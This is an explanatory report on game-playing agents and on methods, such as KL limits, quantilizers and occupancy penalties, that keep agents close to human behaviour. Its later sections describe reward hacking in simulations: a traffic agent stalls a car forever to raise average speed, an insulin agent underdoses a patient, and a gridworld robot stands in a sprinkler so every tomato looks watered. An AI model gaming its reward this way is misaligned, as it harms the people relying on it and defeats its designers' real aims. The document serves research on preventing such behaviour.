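The early tests mostly used fast video games, where developers had to show that their agents weren't winning because of their reflexes. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained thirty agents to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and a player who tags an opponent sends them back to their starting point. The agents saw the screen as a person does, acted through a simulated gamepad, and played with and against one another on maps that changed every game. The technology careers site Dice (2019) put their practice at 450,000 games, or about 4.3 years of play at five minutes each.

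On maps that neither side had seen, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people with experience of such games. The agents also responded faster to a newly visible opponent (258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people) and tagged more accurately (80%, compared with 48%). Jaderberg and colleagues therefore lowered the finished agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents then won less often, but still more often than people did.

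DeepMind also trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won only 21% of the time against them, according to DeepMind's *Capture the Flag*. If the delay adds to the original agents' 258 milliseconds, these agents took about 525 milliseconds to respond, close to the human figure. In a separate test of the original agents, two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games.

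OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the game Dota 2, had far more practice. Over 180 days of training, it played the 45,000 years of Dota 2 that Chollet cited. It beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls reaction time the key measure of dexterity in the game. Because reliable figures for professionals were hard to find, the paper gives only a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds for comparison.

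Two games are weak evidence, and the agents' near-perfect record in public play is stronger. Their strategy also changed during training in a way that reflexes don't explain. Early on, they put large group fights ahead of building up resources, and fell far behind if their opponents avoided fighting. They later began to concentrate resources in their strongest heroes, as human players commonly do.

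Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had more mixed results with the fighting game Blade & Soul. They delayed their agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, to match professional players' average reaction time, and gave both sides the same character and skills. Training took two weeks, equivalent to four years of play. They varied the rewards to produce agents with three fighting styles, and five professionals played against these agents.

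| Style | Wins–losses against professionals | Win rate against a baseline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11–1 | 59.5% |
| Balanced | 5–7 | 63.8% |
| Defensive | 5–5 | 63.2% |

The balanced and defensive agents trained alongside the aggressive one and had the same delay, but they didn't beat the professionals. In interviews, the professionals said that people often need breaks between exchanges and that the aggressive agent never allowed them any. The last column of the table supports this explanation. It shows results over 1,000 games against an agent trained by ordinary self-play. That opponent doesn't tire, and the aggressive style did slightly worse against it than the other styles did. With only 34 games against professionals, though, the differences between styles are uncertain.

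*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo. In October 2021, four copies of Sophy beat four of the world's best players by 104 points to 52. Sophy raced with no added delay and responded in about 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 milliseconds often quoted for professional athletes.

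To see how much this mattered, Wurman and colleagues retrained the agent with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three versions set superhuman lap times when driving alone on a single track, Lago Maggiore. The result may not carry over to racing, because a driver alone on a familiar track can prepare for every corner, while other cars do unexpected things.

The time trials against people give better evidence that Sophy's advantage lay in its choices. In July 2021, Valerio Gallo, one of the world's top players, lapped Lago Maggiore in 114.466 seconds and lost to Sophy, which took 114.249. During the trial he could watch a "ghost" car that followed Sophy's route. He later drove the track in 114.181 seconds, faster than the lap that had beaten him. Igor Fraga, who lost to Sophy on another track, said of the way it took corners that "we never realized it" was possible. Gallo is only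 one driver and might have got faster anyway, but his improvement suggests that Sophy had found a route that people could drive but hadn't thought of.

Sophy became faster than 95% of human players after a day or two of training, then took at least nine more days to gain the last few tenths of a second. By the end, it was also more consistent than people, with an average lap on Lago Maggiore about as fast as the best lap by any of more than 17,700 players. It is now a permanent feature of a game with millions of players, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026).

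Sophy drove for more than 45,000 hours in training, or about five years. The Quake III, Blade & Soul and Gran Turismo agents thus each played for between four and just over five years, not much more than the 3.3 years a professional gets in a decade. Superhuman play at human speed therefore doesn't always require centuries of practice, though these agents spent all of their time on one game, and Sophy trained for particular tracks.

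### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag. Each piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until that piece fights. Players take turns, so physical speed gives no advantage. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ataraxos, an agent that learned the game entirely through self-play. It finished 163 million games in a week of training. A person who played one game every half hour, without sleeping, would need about 9,300 years to play that many.

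Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more major Stratego titles than anyone else. Sokota and colleagues spread the games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare, paid him extra for wins and draws, and told him that the agent would not adapt to his play. He could therefore look for a weakness and keep exploiting it.

The best strategy in Stratego often mixes several moves. Opponents can easily read a player who always or never bluffs in a certain position, so a strong player bluffs unpredictably and about as often as the position calls for. Practice therefore has to teach the agent how often to make each move. Players noticed that Ataraxos used some bluffs less than people do and others that people consider far too risky. It placed strong pieces near the front more often than people do, and kept its scouts, the pieces that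 can cross the board in one move, until late in the game. All of these choices are open to any human player. Players also found Ataraxos uncannily lucky, as if it always had the right piece in the right place.

More practice doesn't always make a stronger agent. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego agent, trained on about 5.5 billion games, more than thirty times as many as Ataraxos. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the top players who faced it won. Ataraxos won 38 and lost 2 at the 2025 championship. The opponents were different, but such a large gap suggests that Ataraxos learned much more from each game.

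### Separating practice from everything else

These agents had other advantages besides practice, and search during play is the easiest of them to measure. Before each move, Ataraxos takes about 1.26 seconds to guess at the hidden pieces, play out possible continuations, and adjust its choice. Sokota and colleagues rated it at 2,218 with search and 2,095 without, so the version with search should score about 67% against the version without.

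Ataraxos also played Niemeijer with and without search in Barrage, a form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, it won 26 games, lost 21 and drew 3. With search, it won 31, lost 14 and drew 5, even though Niemeijer had by then played 50 games against a similar opponent. The learned policy alone therefore did slightly better than the top-ranked player.

But search depends on practice, because Ataraxos uses its trained networks to guess the hidden pieces, choose moves in the continuations and evaluate the resulting positions. The search also includes a KL penalty that keeps its choice close to the trained policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, the agent's rating fell to 1,733, far below its rating without search.

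The Generals.io agent chooses each move directly from its network, without search. In 2026 it beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it topped the public ladder's weekly standings for ten weeks in a row. It trained for 260 billion timesteps, according to a page about the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. If each timestep is a half-second turn, that is over 4,000 years of play.

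The effects of network design and training method are harder to separate from those of practice. Gran Turismo Sophy's team lost to the human drivers 86–70 in July 2021, less than four months before it beat them. In between, Wurman and colleagues enlarged the network, changed the training and some of the rewards, and gave the agent better opponents to practise against, so we can't tell how much any one change contributed. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues improved play without extra practice by averaging the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. From round 4,000 on, the averaged network was stronger than the latest one by a mean of 65 rating points.

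Agents don't get tired, so an agent could win more often than a person who knows just as much. Only some of the tests allowed for this. Niemeijer had three weeks to play his 20 games of Stratego, but the Blade & Soul professionals couldn't rest even between exchanges.

The simplest way to isolate the effect of practice is to compare one agent with itself at different stages of training. AlphaStar, for example, climbed the ladder between its 27-day and 44-day snapshots, under the same limits and against the same pool of human opponents. Straka and colleagues give more detail, although they were studying a way to speed up training rather than the value of practice. Five of their runs used the final agent's settings and differed only in their random starting point. The team rated each run after the equivalent of about 19 years of play and again after about 39.

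| Run | Rating after about 19 years | Rating after about 39 years | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,971 | 2,105 | 134 |
| 2 | 996 | 1,669 | 673 |
| 3 | 963 | 1,934 | 971 |
| 4 | 1,937 | 2,133 | 196 |
| 5 | 1,918 | 2,114 | 196 |

Runs 2 and 3 made huge gains because they were still at a beginner's level at the first rating. For the other three, doubling the practice added 134 to 196 points, enough for the later version to score between 68% and 76% against the earlier one. The network, rules and speed limit stayed the same, and the opponents were other agents, so neither search nor fatigue can account for the gain. Practice was not quite the only thing that changed, because the algorithm makes smaller adjustments as training goes on. Luck also mattered a great deal, since the best run was about 1,000 points ahead of the worst after the same 19 years of play.

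None of the tests described here made the same comparison with people as the opponents. To do that, researchers would have to train separate agents for different lengths of time, tune each one for the practice it gets, and have rested human players face all of them under the same speed limit.

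## From single decisions to whole runs: what per-decision limits leave open

The caps on AlphaStar's clicks ruled out some actions and left the agent free to choose among the rest. A stricter per-decision limit also keeps the agent's action probabilities close to a person's at each decision. AlphaStar's KL penalty encouraged this during training. A policy that is close to human at every decision can still produce games that are not human-like, because small departures add up over a run, and each decision changes the situation in which the agent makes the next one.

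### How small departures add up

Write $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen and done by decision $t$, $a_t$ for the action it then takes, $\pi$ for its policy and $H$ for the human policy. Under the agent's policy, a run $\tau$ of $T$ decisions has the probability

$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(h_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,p(h_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The factors marked $p$ describe how the world responds, including the map, the dice and the other players. They are the same whoever is acting, so they cancel when we divide the run's probability under the agent's policy by its probability under the human one. Taking logarithms turns the remaining product into a sum:

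$$\ln\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_H(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{H(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Now average both sides over the runs that the agent produces. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the agent's runs and human runs. On the right, averaging over the agent's possible actions in a given situation turns each term into the divergence at that decision. The result is the chain rule for KL divergence:

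$$D_{KL}(P_\pi\,\|\,P_H)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,H(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right]$$

If the divergence is 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 decisions, it totals 10 nats over the run. This total is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so it corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1 that a run came from the agent rather than a person.

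Nobody would notice a difference of 0.01 nats at a single decision. If people attack or retreat with probability 0.5 each, an agent that differs from them by 0.01 nats could attack about 57% of the time. Over 1,000 independent decisions, people would attack about 500 times, give or take 16, and the agent about 570 times. An observer who guessed "agent" whenever the count passed 535 would be right almost 99% of the time. About two-thirds of the agent's runs would give odds between roughly 250 to 1 and 2 million to 1 in favor of "agent".

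The total measures how easily an observer could tell the agent from a person, not whether the difference matters. A 10-nat difference may be a harmless habit, such as seventy extra attacks, but it can also be much more specific. Suppose a game has no element of chance, and people reach a certain outcome in one run out of 22,000. A policy that copies only those human runs reaches the outcome every time, and it is also 10 nats away from human play, or 0.01 nats per decision on average over 1,000 decisions. Reinforcement learning favours this second kind of difference because it rewards outcomes.

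### Choosing from the better half, twenty times

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed a way to improve on human choices while limiting the possible harm. MIRI's summary, *New paper*, describes an agent called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions a person might take by how well it expects them to turn out, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one of those at random. Each action counts in proportion to how often people choose it, so with q = 0.1 the agent draws from the best tenth of human behaviour.

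Within that fraction the agent keeps people's relative preferences and scales them up. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out formally, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is for a person. Writing $Q$ for the quantilizer's probabilities and $c(a)$ for any cost that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{H(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_H[c]$$

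With q = 0.1, the agent's expected harm is at most ten times that of copying a person. The method's main attraction is that the designer doesn't need to know what the harm is. But if the agent's ranking also leaves out large benefits, some human actions may do hidden good that makes up for the hidden harm of others. People could then do acceptably on average while the quantilizer picks mostly the harmful actions. Carey proves that when hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

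The bound covers only one choice. Suppose an agent applies q = ½ at each of 20 decisions. People choose from what the agent ranks as the better half only half of the time, so they would do it 20 times in a row in one run out of 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. The agent does it in every run. Each of its runs is therefore about a million times likelier than under human play, although no single choice is more than twice as likely. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per decision and about 13.9 nats for the run. The bound on cost grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2²⁰.

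Whether this matters depends on how the decisions are connected. If an agent chooses one insulin dose for each of 20 patients, one patient's dose can't affect another's health, so the expected harm to each patient, and in total, at most doubles. If the agent chooses 20 doses in a row for the same patient, the harm may depend on how the doses combine. A dangerous sequence that people would produce once in a million runs could happen nearly every time. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

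A designer could keep the bound at 2 for the whole run by making the limit on each decision much stricter. Over 20 decisions, q would have to be about 0.966, so the agent could drop only the worst 3.4% of human choices at each decision. Over 1,000 decisions, it could drop only the worst 0.07% at each, which leaves little room for improvement at any single decision.

The alternative is to rank whole human runs and copy the best fraction, which restores the bound of 1/q for runs of any length. Carey tried a version of this on three simulated tasks in which the score used for ranking differed from the true goal. A one-legged robot, for example, earned points for leaning forward when the designer wanted it to hop along without falling. Agents trained only to maximise these scores did badly at the true goals, and the quantilizers beat them on all three tasks.

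Copying the best 1% of runs worked much better for the robot than imitating all the demonstrations, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Carey's agents were networks that learned to choose actions one at a time and only approximated the selected runs, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them. The method also needs a great many demonstrations, since the best 1% of the 3,835 that Carey collected for the robot is only 38 runs. A perfect version could never produce a run that people don't, which may suit someone who wants human-like behaviour but not someone who wants the agent to discover new strategies.

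### Where the decisions lead

Neither the sum of divergences nor the 1/q bound takes account of where an agent ends up. An agent that prefers one of two equivalent roads departs from human habits without arriving anywhere unusual. One that gives slightly too little insulin each time may bring a patient into a state that a careful doctor would never have allowed. The occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation $s$ and takes each action $a$ there, separates the two cases:

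$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big(P_0(s,a)+\gamma P_1(s,a)+\gamma^2P_2(s,a)+\cdots\big)$$

Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at decision $t$, counting from 0. The discount $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later decisions less weight. This has the same effect as ending the run with probability $1 - \gamma$ after each decision, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to runs of 100 decisions on average. The values add up to 1, and each can be read as a share of the agent's time.

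Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used occupancy measures to study reward hacking, in which an agent does well on the reward it receives, which they call a proxy, but badly by the designer's real aim. Designers usually pick a proxy that correlates with the real aim under ordinary behaviour. Average speed, for instance, is a fair proxy for short journeys while people drive normally. But in a traffic simulation, an agent trained to raise average speed permanently stopped a car on a slip road, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the stopped one waited forever.

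Their main theorem compares a trained policy with a trusted "base" policy, which could be a model of human behaviour. Let $G$ be the trained policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde G$ its gain in average proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. As long as the trained policy does nothing that the base policy never does,

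$$G\;\ge\;\frac{\tilde G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy's occupancy measure from the base policy's. It sums $(\mu_\pi-\mu_{base})^2/\mu_{base}$ over all situations and actions, so it grows quickly when the agent spends time where the base policy rarely goes. If the gain in proxy reward is larger than the square-root term, the true reward must also have risen, so a designer can subtract that term from the reward during training and know that any net gain is real. But the size of this penalty depends on r, which a designer who can't write down the true reward has to guess.

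Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on each action can't give this kind of guarantee. Their proof uses a world with four states. Two are there only to make the proxy agree with the true reward most of the time, and the other two are called Good and Bad. The true reward is +1 in Good and −1 in Bad, and the proxy reverses these values. An agent in Good can stay there or move to Bad, but it can't return from Bad.

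Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and runs average 100 decisions. At each decision in Good, the base policy moves to Bad with probability 1%, and a rival policy with probability 2%. The divergence at that decision is about 0.004 nats. Even so, the rival spends a third less time in Good and a third more in Bad. True reward falls from 0 to −0.083, and proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.083. Averaged over all decisions, the per-action divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, so a designer would have to multiply it by more than 250 to cancel the gain in proxy reward. If runs average 1,000 decisions and the two probabilities shrink to 0.1% and 0.2%, the multiplier has to exceed about 2,600. The occupancy penalty in the theorem is about 0.14 in both cases, which exceeds the gain without any adjustment for run length.

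The result covers nearly every way of measuring and scaling the difference between action probabilities, so no per-action penalty fixed in advance is safe in every environment. A designer may still find a weight that works in one environment. Much of the problem in this example comes from averaging the divergence. If the designer penalised the total divergence over a run instead, the required multiplier would be about 2.5 at one run length and 2.6 at the other.

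Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chooses a patient's insulin doses. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates an automatic controller, so the example concerns closeness to a trusted policy rather than a human one. One trained policy's doses are close to the base policy's but lean slightly towards less insulin. Because glucose carries over from one dose to the next, the shortfalls accumulate, and the patient's typical glucose levels are far outside the healthy range.

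They then trained agents with both kinds of penalty in this and other simulations. In one, the agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. Another is a gridworld, a small grid of squares where a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs with the best version and weight of each penalty. Higher is better, and the glucose and traffic scores are in thousands.

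| Simulation | Base policy | No penalty | Per-action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In glucose control, the per-action penalty prevented disaster but left the patient no better off than under the base policy, while the occupancy penalty closed most of the gap to an agent trained on the true reward. In traffic, where the base policy imitates a standard model of human driving, the two penalties did almost equally well, perhaps because a car that never starts moving acts unusually at every moment, so a per-action penalty can discourage it.

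Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best weights by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do. The choice of weight matters for occupancy penalties too. In the glucose simulation, a weight five times the best one scored −113.3, worse than the base policy. Occupancy is also harder to measure than action probabilities. The researchers trained a second network to distinguish the agent's situations and actions from the base policy's, and used its confidence to estimate how far apart they were.

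A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its situation is the text so far, which it can have reached in only one way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this special case the occupancy divergence, measured in KL, equals the discounted sum of the per-token divergences. They expect the two to differ once models hold long conversations or use tools, because other people and programs then help determine what the model receives next.

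### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty discourages good departures from the base policy as well as bad ones. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often a single penalty weight could separate the two. In each of four gridworlds, they took a safe policy as the reference and trained two others, one that exploited the flawed reward and one that learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any weight would rank the policy that learned from the true reward above both the safe policy and the one that exploited the flawed reward.

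A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose the safe policy earns 0 on the observed reward, the improved policy earns 2 at a divergence of 4, and the hack earns 10 at a divergence of 8. The improvement beats the safe policy only if the weight on divergence is below 0.5, and it beats the hack only if the weight is above 2, so no weight makes it the best of the three. If the hack earns more and is also closer to the safe policy than the improvement is, no weight makes the improvement beat even the hack.

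Opryshko and colleagues tested policies that choose actions with probabilities based on each action's estimated value. In three of the four gridworlds, they found no workable weight in any of ten training runs, but in the fourth they found one in all ten. For policies that usually take the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally take a random one, the share of runs with a workable weight ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on the world and the divergence. One world had no workable weight in any version of the test. In that world, the agent earns 1 point per step for a diamond in the right place and loses 1 for a rock, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10.

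This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because Opryshko and colleagues only scored policies they had already trained. Training new policies with the penalty might have found a better compromise than any of the three. They were also proposing a rival method. Still, the problem they identify is real, and it helps explain why Laidlaw and colleagues did so well in their tomato experiment. Their base policy there was trained on the true reward and then given a 10% chance of acting randomly, so it was already close to the best behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues used a reference policy trained in a version of the environment without the hack, which could be much further from the best behaviour.

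For someone who wants human-like behaviour for its own sake, blocking improvements far from human play is part of the purpose. Ataraxos's risky bluffs in Stratego and Gran Turismo Sophy's new line through a corner were improvements that people hadn't found. A penalty strong enough to keep every run typical of human play would probably have discouraged both.

### Catching engine use in chess

Small deviations from human play can add up over many decisions, which lets an agent drift away from human play but also makes the drift easier for a tester to notice. Investigators of cheating in chess rely on this accumulation when they have no physical evidence. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known method. His model uses a player's rating and an engine's evaluation of the available moves to estimate how often such a player should choose the engine's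 top-ranked move. He then compares that estimate with how often the player actually chose it over many positions.

Suppose honest players at some level choose the engine's top-ranked move in 50% of positions that offer a real choice, and a suspect does so in 57%. In a game with 30 such positions, an honest player matches the engine about 15 times, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The suspect averages 17, which is within one standard deviation. Over 1,000 positions, from about 33 games, the suspect makes about 570 matches where 500 are expected. That is 4.4 standard deviations above the expected number, and about one honest player in 200,000 would match the engine that often by chance. The numbers are the same as for the agent that attacks 57% of the time, and in both cases a single decision is not enough to detect the difference.

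The threshold has to be high because officials check many players. If they screened 100,000 honest players and flagged everyone more than 3 standard deviations above expectation, they would accuse about 135 of them. With a threshold of 4.4 standard deviations, they would probably accuse one or none.

A careful cheat is harder to catch, but pooling works much better when the tester knows where cheating would help most. In Keren's experiment, one well-timed hint per game was worth about 140 rating points. Suppose an honest player would have found the hinted move 30% of the time. The hint then raises the average number of matches per game from 15 to 15.7, and a tester who counts all moves alike needs about 300 games to reach 4.4 standard deviations. If the tester can identify the critical position in each game, about ten games are enough, because the chance that an honest player finds all ten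 moves is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

Errors in the model of human play add up just as cheating does. A young player who improves faster than their rating may match the engine 57% of the time without cheating, and the test will flag them after enough games. The same problem affects anyone who tests an agent against a model of people. A tester who used the chess network without clock times as the standard would eventually flag real people, because they make more mistakes in time trouble than the network does.

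People who test agents have some advantages over chess officials. They can have the agent play as many runs as they like, and with access to the policy, they can read its probabilities directly instead of estimating them from its moves. They can also look for patterns that no single decision contains. The missing control groups in AlphaStar's replays were a clue of this kind, since any player might go a minute without using one.

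### Limits that cover a whole run

To bound whole runs, a limit on divergence has to apply to the total over the run, not to each decision or to the average. If the total is limited to 0.01 nats, an event that happens in 1 of 1,000 human runs can happen in at most about 8 of 1,000 agent runs. If the limit is instead 0.01 nats per decision, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions per run could cause the same event every time. But the limit on the total leaves the agent little freedom. If it spread the 0.01 nats equally over 1,000 choices between attack and retreat, it could attack at most 50.2% of the time where humans attack 50% of the time.

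Under a limit on the total, harmless habits use up the allowance, which is a reason to limit occupancy instead. But the occupancy measure captures only how often things happen on average, not how they are arranged within runs. A car that speeds for six minutes of every hour-long drive and a car that speeds throughout one drive in ten can have the same occupancy measure, although the second is much less like an ordinary driver. To tell them apart, the tester has to include the relevant history in the definition of the situation, such as how long the car has been speeding or, for insulin, the recent doses.

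The choice of divergence matters most for rare events. Suppose an agent spends 1% of its time in a situation that is 1,000 times as common for it as for people. That situation contributes about 0.07 to the KL divergence and about 10 to the chi-squared divergence. A penalty based on KL may therefore allow the agent to briefly enter situations that people almost never encounter, while one based on chi-squared penalizes this much more heavily. A quantilizer over whole runs is stricter in one respect, because it lets the probability of any outcome increase by a factor of at most 1/q, however rare the outcome is.

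Each of these limits also needs a human standard for the situations the agent reaches. Recorded human behaviour gives little guidance about situations people avoid, so a model fitted to it has to extrapolate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that a cautious imitator in an unfamiliar setting has to give real probability to actions the person would never take, so an agent can take those actions while staying close to the imitator.

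## Keeping a self-play agent close to recorded human behaviour

For anything as complicated as driving, a designer has to get the human standard from recordings. The usual method is to pull the policy towards an imitation model, called a human anchor, during training. DeepMind used this method to make AlphaStar stronger. In games where players have to cooperate as well as compete, an anchor can also steer self-play towards habits that people already share.

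### Conventions that only copies share

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent doesn't need to know its opponent's habits. Sound self-play methods approach a strategy that, in a balanced game, won't lose on average to any opponent.

That guarantee no longer holds when players can help each other. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. Each driver moves to their own left or their own right, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Everyone going left works perfectly, and so does everyone going right. During self-play, whichever habit happens to be slightly more common early on earns more reward, so further practice makes it more common still. An agent that ends up going left will score 1 with every copy of itself but 0 with every driver in France, where people drive on the right.

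Diplomacy is full of choices like this. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so if two allies have two equally good ways to attack a third player, each has to guess which one the other expects.

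Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, with no human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is purely competitive, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. They then trained DORA for the seven-player game and ran games with one copy of an agent and six copies of a different agent. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares, so seven equally good players average 14.3%.

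| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human games, did terribly among DORAs, while DORA was slightly below average among SearchBots. DORA also had trouble with partners that weren't human-like. Two DORA runs that used the same method with different random seeds each did badly among copies of the other. Each run seems to have developed conventions that outsiders couldn't follow. Another agent started from human games but otherwise learned by nearly the same method as DORA. It did far better than DORA among SearchBots, probably because its conventions grew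 out of human ones.

### Diplomacy agents with a human anchor

A year later, the same group added a penalty for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, had each simulated player maximise its expected score minus λ times the KL divergence of its policy from an anchor τ fitted to human games. If action *a* has expected score $Q(a)$, the best policy under this penalty is

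$$\pi(a)=\frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}$$

Suppose people choose a rare move 10% of the time, and it is worth a tenth of a win more than the usual one. The player chooses the rare move 11% of the time with λ = 1, 23% with λ = 0.1, and over 99.9% with λ = 0.01. As λ decreases, the player's behaviour therefore shifts from close to imitation to close to pure score-seeking.

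People differ in how carefully they play, so the agent, Diplodocus, treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ. It looks for a good reply to that mixture, both in training and before each move in a real game. In the tournament version, its own λ after the first turn was only 0.0001. At that setting, if one move is worth a thousandth of a win more than another, the odds of choosing it over the other are multiplied by about 22,000. Diplodocus is therefore hardly constrained to play human moves. The anchor mostly shapes how it expects everyone else to play, which makes it better suited to playing with people than to imitating them.

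Sixty-two people played in a 200-game tournament, with six people and one agent in each game. They knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The table ranks the agents by Elo rating among the 43 players, both humans and agents, who played at least five games. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how strongly training kept them close to the anchor. BRBot was trained to exploit an imitation of human play.

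| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger pull | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that this is too few games to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or even that it is clearly better than BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much more convincing. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

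An agent that started self-play from human games, but wasn't kept close to human play during training, became worse at predicting people's moves as training went on. Diplodocus, which was kept closer to human play, became a stronger player and still predicted people's moves well.

### Half an hour of human driving

Drivers, like Diplomacy players, have their own goals but depend on one another's habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data it takes to make a self-play driver conform to those habits. They call their method spiced self-play.

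The simulator recreates nine-second scenes that cars from the self-driving company Waymo recorded in real traffic. Each of up to 32 road users starts at its recorded starting position, and its goal is its recorded final position. Ten times a second, it chooses how far to move and how much to turn, within physical limits on acceleration and steering. It receives +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward doesn't cover lanes, speed or right of way.

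Training has two stages:

1. **Fitting the anchor.** Cornelisse and colleagues took 200 scenes in which an expert was driving the Waymo car by hand, which gave them 30 minutes of driving. For each tenth of a second they worked out which action would reproduce the car's movement, then trained a network to give those actions the highest possible probability.
2. **Self-play with a penalty.** They froze the anchor and trained a new network from scratch, with every road user in a scene controlled by the same policy.

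The second stage minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{RL}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, τ is the anchor and $o$ is what the agent observes. The first term is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, and λ is 0.075. The average covers situations that the agent reaches, so the anchor also influences the agent in situations that don't appear in the 30 minutes of recordings.

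Spiced self-play puts the anchor first in the divergence, whereas the Diplomacy penalty puts it second, and this changes what the penalty discourages. If the agent gives a probability of 5% to an action that the anchor rates at one in a million, the spiced penalty is about 0.05 nats, whereas the Diplomacy penalty would be about 0.49. If the agent instead almost never does something that people do 5% of the time, the two figures swap. Spiced self-play therefore pushes the agent to keep doing what people do, but only lightly penalises occasional actions that people almost never take. In this simulator, the reward discourages such actions when they cause crashes.

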